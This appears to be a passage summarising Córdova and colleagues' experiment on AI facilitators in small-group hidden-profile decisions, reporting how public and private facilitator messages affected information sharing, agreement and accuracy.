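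Messages to the whole group significantly increased the number of unshared facts mentioned about the right candidate, which broadened the discussion in the way that matters most for a hidden profile. These groups still shared fewer than half of those facts. Private messages did not significantly increase sharing, but groups that received them repeated commonly known facts about half as often, after adjusting for how much they had discussed.

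Both kinds of facilitation improved the result equally, so the extra facts can't fully explain the improvement. Facilitated groups also wrote about 60 per cent more messages agreeing on a candidate and were much more likely to vote unanimously. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate. Some of the improvement may come from groups in which two people already had the right answer and the third came to agree. In that case, the facilitator helped the group exploit what it had found as well as explore.

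Participants in Córdova and colleagues' study gave the discussion's flow about the same rating with and without a facilitator, but the researchers did not measure how closely each message followed from the last. Participants preferred the facilitator that wrote to everyone, and some disliked the idea of a facilitator telling each member something different.

The experiment can't show which of the three actions helped, because every facilitator could use all of them. The members of each group were also strangers whose facts pointed them towards different candidates, so they disagreed from the start. A group that starts out agreeing on the wrong option may be harder to help.

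Córdova and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a language model increased information sharing but did not reliably make decisions more accurate. The model did no better than a participant given the facilitator's role. Their own experiment did not test simply requiring groups to list all their facts at the start. That rule worked very well for groups of agents, and it would take a human group only a few minutes.
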